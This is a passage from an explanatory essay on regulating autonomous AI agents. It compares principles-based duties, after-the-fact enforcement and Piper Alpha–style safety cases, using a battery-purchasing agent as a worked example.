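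Open-ended duties leave the hard decisions to courts and regulators, who can look at everything that happened. UK Finance, a British banking industry body that represents about 300 firms, backed principles over new rules in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) and warned against "premature" guidance on agents. But it also said that firms don't know how much human oversight regulators expect, which makes it hard to be confident that they comply. It proposes more discussion with regulators, but small firms that aren't at those meetings won't benefit from informal understandings reached there.

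Enforcement after the fact also relies on a penalty arriving in time to change behaviour. Reed and colleagues argue that retrospective supervision is no longer an effective way to manage risk when AI acts autonomously. An agent can repeat a bad decision thousands of times in an afternoon, while an employee may repeat it a few times before a manager notices. A fine the following year may still persuade other companies to take more care.

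The third approach has a long history outside AI. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their installation was safe enough. The operator has to identify its own hazards, so the regulator doesn't need to foresee them all. But preparing a safety case can become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that caused the crash.

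Much of the evidence about an agent would have to come from its developer. UK Finance says vendors may be unwilling to give banks enough documentation to show compliance. A duty that bound only the deployer would require the battery buyer to prove things about a model it can't inspect. Large developers could also afford millions of trials more easily than new ones, so a regulator would need to ask for less evidence when an agent could do less harm.

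A useful safety case for the purchasing agent would support each claim with its own kind of evidence. The developer could show from the code that the agent can't spend more than £20,000. It could use 3,000 trials without a wrong order to support a claim that the agent orders the wrong battery less than once in 1,000 orders. The developer might have no good evidence about how the agent negotiates with an unfamiliar supplier's agent. The regulator could then limit the agent to suppliers whose agents it has been tested with, or let it deal with any supplier but require a manager to approve the first order from each new one.
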